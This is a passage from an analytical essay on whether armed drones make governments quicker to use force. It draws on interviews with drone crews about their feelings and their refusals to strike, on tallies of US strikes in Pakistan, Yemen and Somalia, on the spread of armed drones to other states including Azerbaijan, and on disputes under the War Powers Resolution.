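Campo's interviews do not support the idea that long surveillance creates a bond with the target. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of British Reaper operations, describes a visual intimacy that can make targets seem human again. But none of Campo's interviewees said they had formed a personal connection with someone they had tracked, however long they had watched. People who had fired using high-definition video said the sharper picture made no difference to them. Although seeing the victim may matter, a better view does not seem to add much.

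Campo had commanded a drone weapons squadron and wanted the Air Force to answer its critics in public, so he was not a neutral interviewer. Crew members may have been reluctant to tell a senior officer that they enjoyed killing or had grown attached to a target.

We also cannot generalize from American and British crews to Ukrainian ones. Many Ukrainian operators wear video goggles and steer small drones packed with explosives into soldiers or vehicles. The video comes from the weapon itself and cuts out at impact, although a second drone may film the result. These operators usually work close enough to the front for artillery and enemy drones to reach them, and they are defending their own country. Because they kill through a screen but are not safe themselves, their experience could help separate the effect of the screen from the effect of safety. Surveys of Air Force crews in Nevada cannot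 separate the two, because those crews work through a screen and are also safe.

### From feelings to restraint

Even if the surveys and interviews are accurate and drone crews feel a good deal about killing, they may not kill less readily. Everyone Campo interviewed had killed, including those who suffered for it. One man became sad the day after his first strike but never doubted that the people he had killed needed to die. Four people said they were averse to killing by drone but would do it anyway, out of duty or to avoid letting down their squadron.

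Some distress came from killing too few of the enemy. One crew member felt like a failure "because we didn't kill all those enemy", and felt better only after a controller on the ground called to say the strike had helped friendly troops escape. Five of the six missions that caused the most serious reactions involved dead or wounded soldiers on the crew's own side. A crew member who has watched allies die may well fire sooner the next time.

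Low distress is equally poor evidence that crews are callous. Former fighter and bomber pilots reported the fewest negative emotions after their first drone strike, and 90 per cent of them had felt psychologically ready for it. They may have been hardened, but they may also have been better prepared, or have thought carefully beforehand about when killing is justified. The Air Force also screens its pilots for emotional problems before training them.

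None of this evidence covers people who have left. A survey of serving crews leaves out anyone who quit in disgust, and Campo's sample leaves out those who never fired. An Air Force psychologist told him that at least ten Predator and Reaper crew members had come off flying duty in four years because of an aversion to killing. Leaving such people out makes crews look less distressed and more willing to kill than the full group who started the job.

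Refused strikes are more direct evidence. Campo found 22 people, over a third of those he asked about it, who had delayed or refused a strike because something "did not feel right". All 22 believed they had prevented unintended casualties. Separately, four of the 111 had opted out of a mission to avoid killing. Two told their commanders and two quietly rearranged the flying schedule. Grossman had written that he could not find any case of someone refusing to kill at what he called maximum range. Campo found several at a much greater range, which is strong evidence against the idea that resistance to killing disappears with distance.

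Still, nobody checked whether the 22 were right that they had prevented harm. Campo also had no comparison group of crews in F-16s or B-52s, so his figures cannot show whether drone crews refuse more or less often than others. He recommended that future researchers compare the two. Even if drone crews did refuse more often, the reason might be less conscience than opportunity, because a Predator can circle for most of a day while its crew wait for a better moment. Civilian deaths per strike would be a weaker test of restraint, because drones and jets often fly different missions and the number of deaths also depends on the weapon, the intelligence and how crowded the place is.

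Some squadrons pressure crews to fire. "Striking is street cred, whether you admit publicly or not," one interviewee told Campo. Another described flying with a pilot who announced at the start that he was "not a shooter". The interviewee finished the mission, refused to fly with him again, and said that people like him put ground troops at greater risk. This pressure could lower a crew's threshold for firing no matter how vividly they see the target, and it could do so just as easily in a squadron of crewed jets.

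### Who decides to strike

Crews have limited control over how readily their side uses force. When a drone supports troops on the ground, a controller with those troops usually passes on the request for a strike and gives the final clearance. Rules of engagement set out in advance whom the crew may attack. According to *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), one round-the-clock Reaper patrol has a staff of 210, including intelligence analysts and lawyers. One of Campo's interviewees, who said "I am the last cog in a wheel of U.S. national policy," took neither pain nor pride in the work.

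A drone crew can refuse a strike that a commander has approved, but it cannot lawfully carry out an unapproved one. A reluctant crew can therefore raise the threshold for using force above the one its commanders set. A callous crew cannot openly lower that threshold, but it might still make strikes more likely by refusing less often, or by describing an ambiguous object as a rifle when it asks for approval. If a government attacks more often because it has drones, the people who write the rules and give the orders are more likely than the crew to be the cause. Alston's warning, as Reuters reported it, was about killings "ordered" far from the battlefield.

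An autonomous weapon would remove the crew's chance to refuse, because no one would be watching if a child walked up to the target or if the targeted man turned out to be carrying a shovel rather than a weapon. An officer who approves names from a machine-made list might still refuse, but would not necessarily have watched the person for hours first. Removing the crew would also spare people the guilt and exhaustion that Chappelle and Campo recorded, which is a real argument for automation. Human refusals can also be mistakes, since a crew that holds fire may leave allied troops under attack.

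Campo concluded that the debate about drones had focused too much on physical distance. He wanted it to address automation instead, particularly who identifies a valid target, how the decision to fire comes about and who bears responsibility for the death. Programmers can tell a weapon to abort under conditions they anticipate. But the 22 who delayed or refused a strike often acted on a vague feeling that the scene was wrong, which would be hard to write as a rule in advance.

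## American drone strikes and the spread of armed drones

Governments' decisions to strike are easier to trace than the feelings of drone crews, because strikes leave craters, are reported in the news and are sometimes officially announced. The record of American drone strikes outside declared battlefields now covers 24 years, four presidents and several sharp changes in the rules.

### The record since 2002

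In November 2002 a CIA drone killed five suspected members of al-Qaeda in Yemen. That was the only known American strike there under George W. Bush, according to *Eroding Transparency* (2020) by Airwars, a non-profit that tracks civilian deaths from air power. The CIA began its campaign in Pakistan in June 2004 by killing a Taliban commander, Nek Mohammed. Ten years later Zenko (2014), of the Council on Foreign Relations, put the total there at 371 strikes.

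Most of those came under Barack Obama. Truthdig's *More Than 2,400 Killed in Obama's Drone Wars* reprints figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom. The Bureau counted more than 390 drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia in Obama's first five years, eight times as many as in Bush's whole presidency.

No single organisation's count covers the whole period, so the table below combines several. The Pakistani figures come from *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025), published by New America, a Washington think tank. Most of the Somali figures come from New America's *So This Is What ‘America First’ Looks Like*, but the latest is the sum of the US military's own totals. The Yemeni figures come from yearly totals in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) for Obama's presidency and from Airwars for Trump's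 first term.

| Country | Bush | Obama | Trump, first term | Biden | Trump, second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 48 | 353 | 13 | 0 | 0 by June 2025 |
| Yemen, jihadist groups only | 1 | 153 by June 2016 | 196 by October 2020 | About 10 reported | 21 reported by March 2026 |
| Somalia | A few | 48 | 219 | 51 | 228 by 1 December 2026 |

Somalia is now the main theatre. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations there, told Army Times that it had carried out 10 strikes in 2024 and 124 in 2025 (*US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year*, 2026). By 1 December 2026 it had declared another 104 (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026). Officially, American forces had not struck the north-eastern region of Puntland since May, but Somali media reported American strikes there in early November. According to a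 Guardian investigation that DeCamp summarises, the United Arab Emirates has also been carrying out undeclared drone strikes in Puntland, from a base it shares with the United States.

Just Security's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* reports that the US government has not confirmed a strike on al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch since 2020. Local reports suggest that the strikes have continued. According to DeCamp's *Trump Continues Yemen Drone War With Virtually No Media Attention*, the Yemen Data Project, which records air raids in the country, found reports of eight American drone strikes in Biden's last year and 16 in Trump's first year back. Xinhua's *Suspected U.S. drone strike kills alleged al-Qaeda member in SE Yemen* (2026) cites an anonymous local official in describing a recent suspected American strike on a car on 22 September.

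### How the counts differ

The trackers disagree mainly because the government has released so little information. The Columbia Law School Human Rights Institute explains that the Bureau, New America and Long War Journal, a website that follows jihadist groups, built their totals from news reports. Reporters miss strikes in remote places and sometimes blame the United States for attacks by others. The totals also change as researchers review old incidents. New America's count of strikes in Pakistan under Obama rose from 333 in its June 2016 data to 353 later, although the last of those strikes was in May 2016.

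In 2016 the Obama administration published a total of 473 strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* compared this with an independent estimate of 578. Part of the gap arises because the independent estimate includes 50 strikes under Bush and the official figure stops at the end of 2015. The counts of civilian deaths differed much more. The government reported between 64 and 116, while the independent estimate was 474.

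Sources also differ in what they count as a strike. Airwars counts "actions", which include ground raids. In March 2025, the United States resumed bombing the Houthis, the movement that controls Yemen's capital, in a campaign that lasted until May. Just Security puts the campaign at more than 1,100 strikes. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 over the same 53 days, presumably because it grouped together bombs that others counted individually. For Somalia in 2025, AFRICOM's figure is 124, while New America's *A Guide to Trump’s Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) lists 126 operations and Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) reports 132 strikes.

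Few of these totals count only drone strikes. New America marked which attacks between 2009 and June 2016 involved something other than a drone, such as a jet or a cruise missile. It found none among 335 strikes in Pakistan, 16 of 153 in Yemen and 9 of 26 in Somalia. Nobody can make the same division for Somalia today, because AFRICOM withholds details of the units and aircraft involved from announcements such as *U.S. Forces Conduct Strike Targeting al-Shabaab* (2026). Crewed aircraft probably carried out some of the recent strikes. *The Escalation of U.S. Airstrikes in Somalia* (2025), an article from West Point's counterterrorism centre, illustrates the first attack of 2025 with a picture of flights from an American aircraft carrier that day.

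### What else changed

Obama might have ordered more attacks even without drones, so the increase in strikes doesn't by itself show that drones lowered the threshold for using force. Other things changed at about the same time. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch formed in 2009 and tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit that Christmas. American agencies had spent years building up intelligence on such groups. Capture had also become harder, since Obama closed the CIA's secret prisons and sent no new detainees to Guantánamo Bay.

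The United States carried out a drone strike in Yemen in 2002, but its next known strike there came seven years later, and only after the enemy had become more threatening. Having armed drones was therefore not enough to lead to regular strikes, but the number of drones also mattered. Former officials interviewed for the Center for a New American Security's *Behind The Magical Thinking* (2018) said their biggest frustration with drones was that there were too few. A larger fleet would have allowed more strikes even if no official's threshold for using force had changed.

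Comparing Pakistan with Somalia gives the best sign in the American record that drones added attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and its own air force, and its government would hardly have tolerated regular bombing by American jets or raids by American soldiers. Crewed missions were more practical in Somalia, which had a weak government and no real air defence. American helicopters flew in and killed an al-Qaeda operative, Saleh Nabhan, in September 2009, and troops raided a hideout of the Islamic State's Somali branch in January 2023. If drones had merely replaced crewed missions, strikes should have been concentrated where such missions were practical. Instead, between 2009 and mid-2016 there were nearly 13 times as many strikes in Pakistan as in Somalia, and drones carried out all of those in Pakistan. The comparison is not conclusive, because Washington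 also had stronger reasons to strike in Pakistan, which sheltered al-Qaeda's leaders and the fighters who crossed the border to attack American troops in Afghanistan.

Trump's first administration used both ground raids and air strikes in Yemen. In January 2017, commandos attacked the village of al-Ghayil. One American and at least 20 villagers died, and aircraft supporting the commandos probably killed many of the villagers. Airwars found no declared or well-reported raids after another bloody one that May, although air strikes continued for years. This is consistent with leaders accepting strikes where they would not accept raids. But the raids had also achieved little, and leaders may have stopped them for that reason rather than because they were dangerous. Replacing raids with strikes may even have saved Yemeni lives, since raids made up at most 3 per cent of the American actions that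 Airwars judged declared or likely but accounted for at least 40 per cent of the civilian deaths.

The 2025 campaign against the Houthis is a reason not to overstate how much drones lower the threshold for using force. The Houthis were attacking ships in the Red Sea and could shoot back at aircraft. The United States still sent carrier jets, and in under two months it carried out more strikes than in its entire campaign against jihadists in Yemen. The risk to pilots did not stop the president from using force when the aim seemed valuable enough.

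### Same drones, different rules

The number of drone strikes has fallen in some years even though drones did not become less capable. In Pakistan the yearly total dropped from 100 in 2010 to 48 in 2012, 22 in 2014 and 10 in 2015. In 2013 Obama adopted a rule that outside war zones American forces should strike only with "near certainty" that no civilians would die. The rule can explain part of the later decline, but the yearly total had already halved before he adopted it. In Yemen the rule seems to have changed how the United States struck more than how often. Strikes there went from 25 in 2013 to 17 in 2014 and 24 in 2015, while New America's lowest estimate of civilian deaths fell from 17 to 5 and then to none.

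Yemen in 2017 is a better test. Within weeks of taking office, Trump's administration labelled three Yemeni provinces "areas of active hostilities", which let the military order strikes without a long White House approval process. The military then declared 133 actions there in a single year, whereas the Bureau had confirmed 150 strikes in Yemen under Bush and Obama together. Over a fifth of the actions that Airwars classed as declared or likely in Trump's first term took place in March 2017.

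Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had grown during the country's civil war, and confirmed strikes had already more than doubled under Obama between 2014 and 2016. Airwars found that the group's growth did not fully explain the increase under Trump, since a response to a growing enemy should have built up gradually. Luke Hartig, a former counterterrorism official in Obama's White House, told Airwars that military officers had wanted to do more before Trump arrived and had a plan ready when he did. Relaxing the rules let them do more with the same drones they had flown the year before.

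The number of strikes then fell again, although nobody had restored the old rules. New guidance in September 2017 brought back "near certainty" about civilians, but it also allowed attacks on rank-and-file fighters and reportedly required less high-level oversight. Airwars counted 21 declared or likely actions in 2019 and 11 in the first ten months of 2020. One likely reason is that fewer targets were left. Earlier strikes had killed many of the group's leaders, according to Just Security, and Emirati-backed forces had driven it out of its strongholds. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, describes the period from mid-2018 as a return to Obama-era norms, so practice may have tightened without any change in the written rules. Strikes also fell in Pakistan under Trump's looser approach, from 13 in his first year to none after mid-2018.

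The swings were larger in Somalia. Yearly strikes averaged about 55 in Trump's first term and 13 under Biden, then rose to 124 in 2025, though drones were available throughout. In 2017 the Pentagon moved approval for strikes away from the White House and required less certainty that civilians would be safe, according to Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. Obama and Biden had kept the power to authorise strikes in Washington, but local commanders regained it in Trump's second term. Long War Journal expects strike numbers to stay high for that reason.

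But the war had changed too. Of the 38 strikes that AFRICOM carried out between February and 10 June 2025, 22 hit the Islamic State's Somali branch, compared with one in all of 2024. Puntland's troops were attacking the group in its mountain caves with American air support. Al-Shabaab, the larger jihadist group in the south, had meanwhile gone on the offensive against the Somali government. Dawan Africa's *AFRICOM says increased Somalia strikes driven by pressure on militants* (2026) reports that General Michael Anderson, AFRICOM's commander, cited both militant activity and the momentum of Somali forces as reasons for the strikes of 2026. The declared strikes in Puntland stopped when its offensive wound down, although neither the drones nor the rules had changed. New America's *Half a Year Without a Strike on ISIS-Somalia?* raises the possibility that the official numbers are incomplete.

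Death tolls roughly indicate how much a commander expected to gain from each strike. AFRICOM's estimates for attacks on al-Shabaab averaged 6.1 militants killed per strike in 2023, 4.2 in 2024 and 1.4 in eight strikes early in 2025, according to *The Escalation of U.S. Airstrikes in Somalia*. A commander who fires at one or two fighters may be acting on weaker reasons than one who waits for six. But he may be protecting allied troops under fire, which is a strong reason to shoot even at a single gunman.

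So the availability of drones cannot explain why American forces struck Somalia 10 times one year and 124 times the next. Changes in the orders, the enemy and the allies on the ground explain much more of the difference. The critics could still be right, though, because they are comparing the present with a world in which Washington had no drones. If every one of those attacks had put a pilot or a platoon at risk, the same relaxed rules might have produced far fewer strikes.

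### What officials said about choosing drones

Loren DeJonge Schulman, writing for CNAS, drew on interviews with former senior officials who had made decisions about drone strikes, mostly in the Obama administration. She concluded that the greatest attraction of drones was that they created options where there had been none, "or none at a cost policymakers feel comfortable with". Some of the officials saw drones as just another step in a long effort to strike without exposing one's own side. Yet Obama's team worried enough that drones would lower the threshold for force to insist that senior officials personally supervise the strikes. Some of the rules that limited strikes were therefore a reaction to the technology, which makes it hard to treat policy and technology as rival explanations.

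Protecting pilots was only part of the appeal of drones. Live video let officials watch places they could not otherwise have seen, and Schulman warns that it could draw them into situations that did not merit American involvement. Secrecy also spared them scrutiny from Congress and the public. Both would lower the threshold for using force even if fear of casualties stayed the same, and neither depends entirely on the aircraft being uncrewed.

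According to a working paper that CNAS (2018) published a week earlier, it would have been unusual for a civilian official in a meeting to propose sending an F-35 or a special forces team to a particular place, since such choices belonged to the military. Proposing a drone was normal, and often expected. If more people feel entitled to suggest an attack, more attacks will come up for decision, even if the person who decides is as strict as before.

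Schulman's interviewees were speaking from memory after years of public criticism of drones, and they could not know what they would have done without drones. Still, the former officials had little to gain from saying that their preferred weapon had made it too easy to use force, and their account fits the comparison between Pakistan and Somalia.

### Who acquires armed drones

The United States is an unusual case because it has bases worldwide and a public tired of long wars. Other countries began to acquire armed drones in larger numbers after 2010. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) traces which countries pursued and obtained them from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to get them, because China began to export drones and non-democracies found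 it easier to buy from China than from earlier suppliers. Countries seeking international status were also more likely to pursue them.

In many of the countries that acquired armed drones more recently, voters cannot punish a leader for casualties, so sparing soldiers' lives should influence leaders less there. These leaders may still value drones for being cheap, accurate or prestigious. Evidence from Washington about the political risks of casualties may not apply to them.

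Türkiye's case shows how hard it is to distinguish attacks that drones add from attacks they carry out in place of other weapons. Türkiye began using its own armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, against the Kurdish militants of the PKK, and in August 2018 killed one of their leaders in northern Iraq. Khalilzada (2022), in *The Proliferation of Combat Drones in Civil and Interstate Conflicts*, calls the TB2 a game-changer because Turkish forces could previously watch insurgents but not hit them quickly. But Turkish jets had already been bombing the PKK in Iraq for years, so Türkiye's use of force across the border did not begin with the drone.

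Armed drones may also reduce the occasions for using force. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, studied all 18 countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019. One of their methods compared each country with itself over time while allowing for worldwide trends. They found that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism. This benefit should be weighed against any extra strikes, but the study did not measure how readily the 18 governments attacked.

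In *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, a master's thesis at Duke University, Hung (2024) paired small states with other countries for each year from 2000 to 2020 and tested whether a pair was more likely to have an international crisis once one of the two had drones. Pairs without drones had a crisis in about 3.8 per cent of years. The estimated rate was 0.7 percentage points higher for pairs with drones, or 0.9 points higher after Hung controlled for wealth, military capability, alliances and type of government. Neither difference was statistically significant.

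This result does not rule out an effect. With the other factors included, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.6 points fewer to 5.4 points more, and the upper end would more than double the risk. The data are also poorly suited to the question. They record crises, which can begin with a threat or a trade embargo, but not which side used force first. Since few public records show when countries obtained drones, Hung counted them as owners only from the first year in which they used one in an attack. A government that bought drones, felt emboldened and started a war would therefore count as having none until the war was under way. One that deterred its enemies by buying drones, and never used them, would never count as an owner. Hung adds that drones might embolden some small states and protect others, so the two effects cancel out on average. A better test would date ownership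 from delivery and record who attacked first.

### Azerbaijan in 2020

The war between Azerbaijan and Armenia from September to November 2020 is the best candidate for a frozen conflict that drones reopened. Since a war in the early 1990s, Armenian forces had held Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan's borders, and several surrounding districts. Azerbaijan attacked with Turkish and Israeli drones, destroyed much of Armenia's armour and air defence, and recovered most of the territory in 44 days. Khalilzada takes the war as evidence that the spread of drones makes states prone to war, and Hung likewise treats it as a case in which drones enabled a small state to go on the offensive.

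Azerbaijan acquired its TB2s in 2020, only months before it attacked. A TB2 can stay airborne for 27 hours with four guided munitions, and Armenia's older air defences coped badly with the aircraft. Having the drones may have made Azerbaijan more willing to attack, but the timing would also fit if the government had already decided to fight and bought them for that purpose. Azerbaijan had been one of Israel's main drone customers for years without launching a war on this scale.

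Azerbaijan had many other reasons to attack. It had never accepted the loss of the territory, a quarter of a century of negotiations had produced no settlement, and the two sides had fought for four days in April 2016. In July 2020 a border clash killed an Azerbaijani general, and crowds in Baku called for war. Türkiye openly backed Azerbaijan, while Russia, Armenia's ally, kept out of the fighting. Azerbaijan had also spent about $24 billion on its armed forces between 2009 and 2018, by Khalilzada's figures, buying artillery and missiles as well as drones.

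By its own count, Azerbaijan lost more than 2,700 soldiers in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, because infantry still had to take the ground. Those losses are hard to reconcile with the usual argument that drones make governments more willing to use force by keeping their own soldiers out of danger. Nothing suggests that Azerbaijan's government expected a war without losses. If drones tipped its decision to attack, they probably did so by improving the chance of winning, as better artillery or crewed bombers might also have done. The case that drones tipped the decision would be much stronger if records showed that Azerbaijan's leaders had considered the same offensive before they had the TB2 drone and rejected it as unwinnable.

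## War powers when no American is at risk

Casualties can restrain a leader through the law as well as through voters. Two American administrations have each argued that the War Powers Resolution's limit on the president's use of force did not apply to a military operation, partly or mainly because the operation put so few Americans in danger. Congress passed the resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973, near the end of the Vietnam War.

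### The 60-day clock

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have long ordered smaller operations on their own authority. Section 4(a)(1) of the War Powers Resolution requires a president who does this to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into "hostilities" or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. Section 5(b) then gives the president 60 days to win Congress's approval or stop. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, notes that a president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. The deadline therefore limits how long a president can use force more than it limits the decision to start, although a president who expects to lose the vote has some reason not to begin.

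Congress has few ways to enforce the deadline. The 1973 law let Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto, but most lawyers have considered that provision unconstitutional since a 1983 Supreme Court decision. A joint resolution would be binding, but the president can veto it, and no war powers resolution has ever overcome a veto, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Judges have dismissed lawsuits over the deadline without deciding whether the president had broken the law. In practice, much depends on whether the president's own lawyers think "hostilities" exist.

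The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities." According to the House committee's report on the bill, quoted in Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, the drafters preferred the term to "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader. They meant it to cover even a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975, however, lawyers for the State and Defense Departments told Congress that they took it to mean American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile forces. The two readings differ most when one side does all the shooting, because an enemy who cannot shoot back is not exchanging fire.

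### Koh's argument about Libya

President Obama ordered air attacks on Libya on 19 March 2011 to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. NATO took over command on 4 April, and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 20 May without a vote in Congress. On 28 June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the operation before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

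In his testimony, Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, began with the vagueness of the word. Congress had deliberately left "hostilities" undefined, he said, so its meaning had to come from practice and from the facts of each case. He then named four facts about Libya that, in combination, took it outside the 60-day rule:

- The mission was limited. American forces supported a NATO operation that the UN Security Council had approved.
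- The exposure of American forces was limited. There had been no American casualties, no serious threat of them and no active exchanges of fire.
- The risk of escalation was limited, because there were no American ground troops.
- The military means were limited. Allies flew most of the strike missions, while the United States mainly supplied intelligence and refuelling, suppressed air defences and fired at selected targets from Predator drones.

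This argument relied heavily on the safety of American forces. The absence of ground troops counted towards both the second factor and the third. Koh also pointed out that the Resolution applies to the "introduction" of American forces into hostilities, which suggested to him that Congress had been thinking mainly of danger to American troops. But he did not claim that safety was enough, and said that if any of the four factors had been missing, "a different legal conclusion might have been drawn". He also denied that his theory disregarded foreign deaths, and argued that the main threat to Libyan civilians was Gaddafi.

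Drones were only part of the operation. Some Americans were flying over Libya in crewed aircraft and drawing danger pay. Koh argued that this pay did not prove there were hostilities, because troops in Greece and dozens of other countries drew similar pay.

Koh cited these precedents to show that Libya was an easy case, but they also make it harder to argue that presidents escape the law because casualties are low, since earlier administrations had avoided it even when Americans were dying. After repeated attacks killed four marines in Lebanon, the Reagan administration denied that the marines there were in hostilities. It did not acknowledge hostilities in Grenada either, where nearly 20 Americans died. More than two dozen American soldiers died in Somalia in 1993, and the Clinton administration did not apply the 60-day rule there.

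Many people in government disagreed with him. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the executive branch, had approved the start of the operation but thought the 60-day limit applied to it. The emptywheel post *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar's-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing* relays journalist Charlie Savage's report that Obama had overruled lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments. The committee invited them to the hearing, but they declined.

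The committee then approved a text stating that American operations in Libya, including "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles", did constitute hostilities. John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said on 1 June that the administration had met the law's requirements. Later that month he wrote to Obama that the administration would break the law unless it obtained authorisation or withdrew. Koh quoted only the earlier statement in his testimony.

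### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs, killing 11 people. President Trump reported the strike to Congress two days later. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes* explains that this report started the 60-day clock. By 2 November, the day before the deadline, 15 strikes had killed 65 people.

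The campaign continued without authorisation from Congress. A few days before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told selected lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. A senior official justified this position to reporters by saying that even on its broadest reading the Resolution was about "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*. The strikes came largely from uncrewed aircraft launched from ships "too far away for the crews of the targeted vessels to endanger American personnel".

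This goes well beyond Koh's argument. The United States was not supporting an allied mission in the Caribbean, and there was no Security Council resolution. The official relied mainly on one of Koh's four factors, the one about danger to American forces, and treated it as close to sufficient.

Critics also see a contradiction, since the administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Koh partly answered this kind of objection in his written replies to senators, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011). He said that lawyers had not generally used the international law of war to decide what "hostilities" means in the Resolution. The administration could therefore say that "armed conflict" and "hostilities" belong to different bodies of law. That does not answer the House committee's report, whose drafters chose "hostilities" as the broader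 term.

The full legal opinion is still secret, so nobody outside government can tell how much it depends on the aircraft being uncrewed. CNN's sources said it equates cartels with terrorists and stresses the deaths drugs cause. Members of Congress read it in November 2025, and one senator said it "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world", according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)'s *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. The ACLU and two other groups sued for its release. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a federal judge in New York found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its working law and ordered the government to hand it over for private review. The government asked him to reconsider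 and was still filing papers on 18 November.

The strikes continued meanwhile, and one on 30 November 2026 killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026). By the next day, the campaign had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). About three-quarters of those deaths came after the deadline.

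Strikes became less frequent after the deadline passed, falling from about one every four days to about one every six. The later rate is based on CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026), which put the total at 69 strikes as of September 2026. The administration's reading of the law seems to have prolonged the campaign without intensifying it.

### A war with American casualties

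The war with Iran is a useful comparison because Iran could shoot back. It began on 28 February 2026, again without a vote in Congress. On 1 May, when the 60 days ran out, Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on 7 April, rather than denying that there had been any. Yet American ships were blockading Iranian ports, and on 4 May a naval mission began in the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian forces attacked it more than ten times in two days. Anderson thinks the administration could have tried Obama's argument about low-risk air operations, but that the scale of the war would have made that argument hard to sustain.

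By 23 July, 18 American troops had died and there had been nearly 500 injuries, according to Michigan Public's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* (2026). Congress voted on both campaigns. The table lists the two main votes on the boats and the June and July votes on Iran.

| Date | Chamber | Campaign | For a halt | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | Senate | Boat strikes | 48 | 51 |
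| 17 December 2025 | House | Boat strikes | 210 | 216 |
| 3 June 2026 | House | Iran | 215 | 208 |
| 23 June 2026 | Senate | Iran | 50 | 48 |
| 23 July 2026 | House | Iran | 214 | 208 |
| 23 July 2026 | Senate | Iran | 47 | 49 |
| 30 July 2026 | Senate | Iran | 49 | 50 |

The June votes were on a single concurrent resolution. The Office of Senator Jack Reed called it the first since 1973 in which both chambers directed a president to end a military conflict. According to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), it was widely seen as non-binding, and the White House said it had "no significance". Fighting was under way again in July.

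These votes offer only weak support for the idea that Congress resists when Americans are dying and lets a safer campaign pass. The successful Iran resolution won only two more votes in the Senate than the failed one on boats, and five more in the House. Iran was also a far bigger war, and an expensive one for voters. OPB's *House approves war powers resolution to halt military action against Iran* (2026) quotes a supporter of the resolution who complained of suffering "at the gas pump" and in the supermarkets. On 23 July, the Senate refused to act although four Americans had died in the previous week.

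The danger to American troops affected the legal argument more than the result. For Iran, the administration had to concede that hostilities had begun and then explain why they were over, and new fighting could undermine that explanation. For the boat strikes, it made no such concession, and it can repeat the same argument as long as the boats cannot hit back.

### What drones added

Presidents did not need drones to get past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999. The United States supplied two-thirds of the aircraft, and pilots faced more than 700 Yugoslav missiles. Anderson lists that campaign among those that an administration continued by reading the law narrowly. The president also did not need drones, or a safe operation, to act without Congress in January 2026, when he sent troops into Venezuela to capture its president, Nicolás Maduro.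 *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the redacted legal defence that the Justice Department published ten days later.

Presidents did not always deny hostilities when they used uncrewed weapons, either. Bill Clinton reported cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan to Congress in 1998, and Trump reported strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Just Security treats such reports as evidence that administrations of both parties regarded strikes from a safe distance as hostilities. But admitting to hostilities significantly constrains a president only in a long campaign that might reach the 60-day limit, so reports of strikes that end in a night are weaker evidence than they seem.

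Drones are well suited to long campaigns because they can watch a stretch of sea for hours and strike repeatedly. But the official's argument about distance would cover a crewed bomber almost as well, since a smuggler's boat could do little to a jet at high altitude either. Both differ more from boarding, the usual way to stop a suspected smuggler. Boarding puts American sailors within reach of the people on the boat, but it also lets them arrest those people instead of killing them. If the official's reading is right, the lethal option is exempt from the war powers time limit because it is safer for Americans.

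In the model from the beginning, suppose that the political effort of winning a vote in Congress adds 20 to the effective drone's total cost, raising it from 25 to 45. With an even chance of success, the threshold rises from 50 to 90. If lawyers then decide that operations endangering no Americans don't need a vote, the threshold drops back to 50. Removing the crew therefore lowers the threshold both by saving lives and by removing the vote. The second reduction is small, however, if presidents can usually continue an operation without Congress's approval, as Clinton did over Kosovo.

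### Autonomous weapons and a definition based on harm

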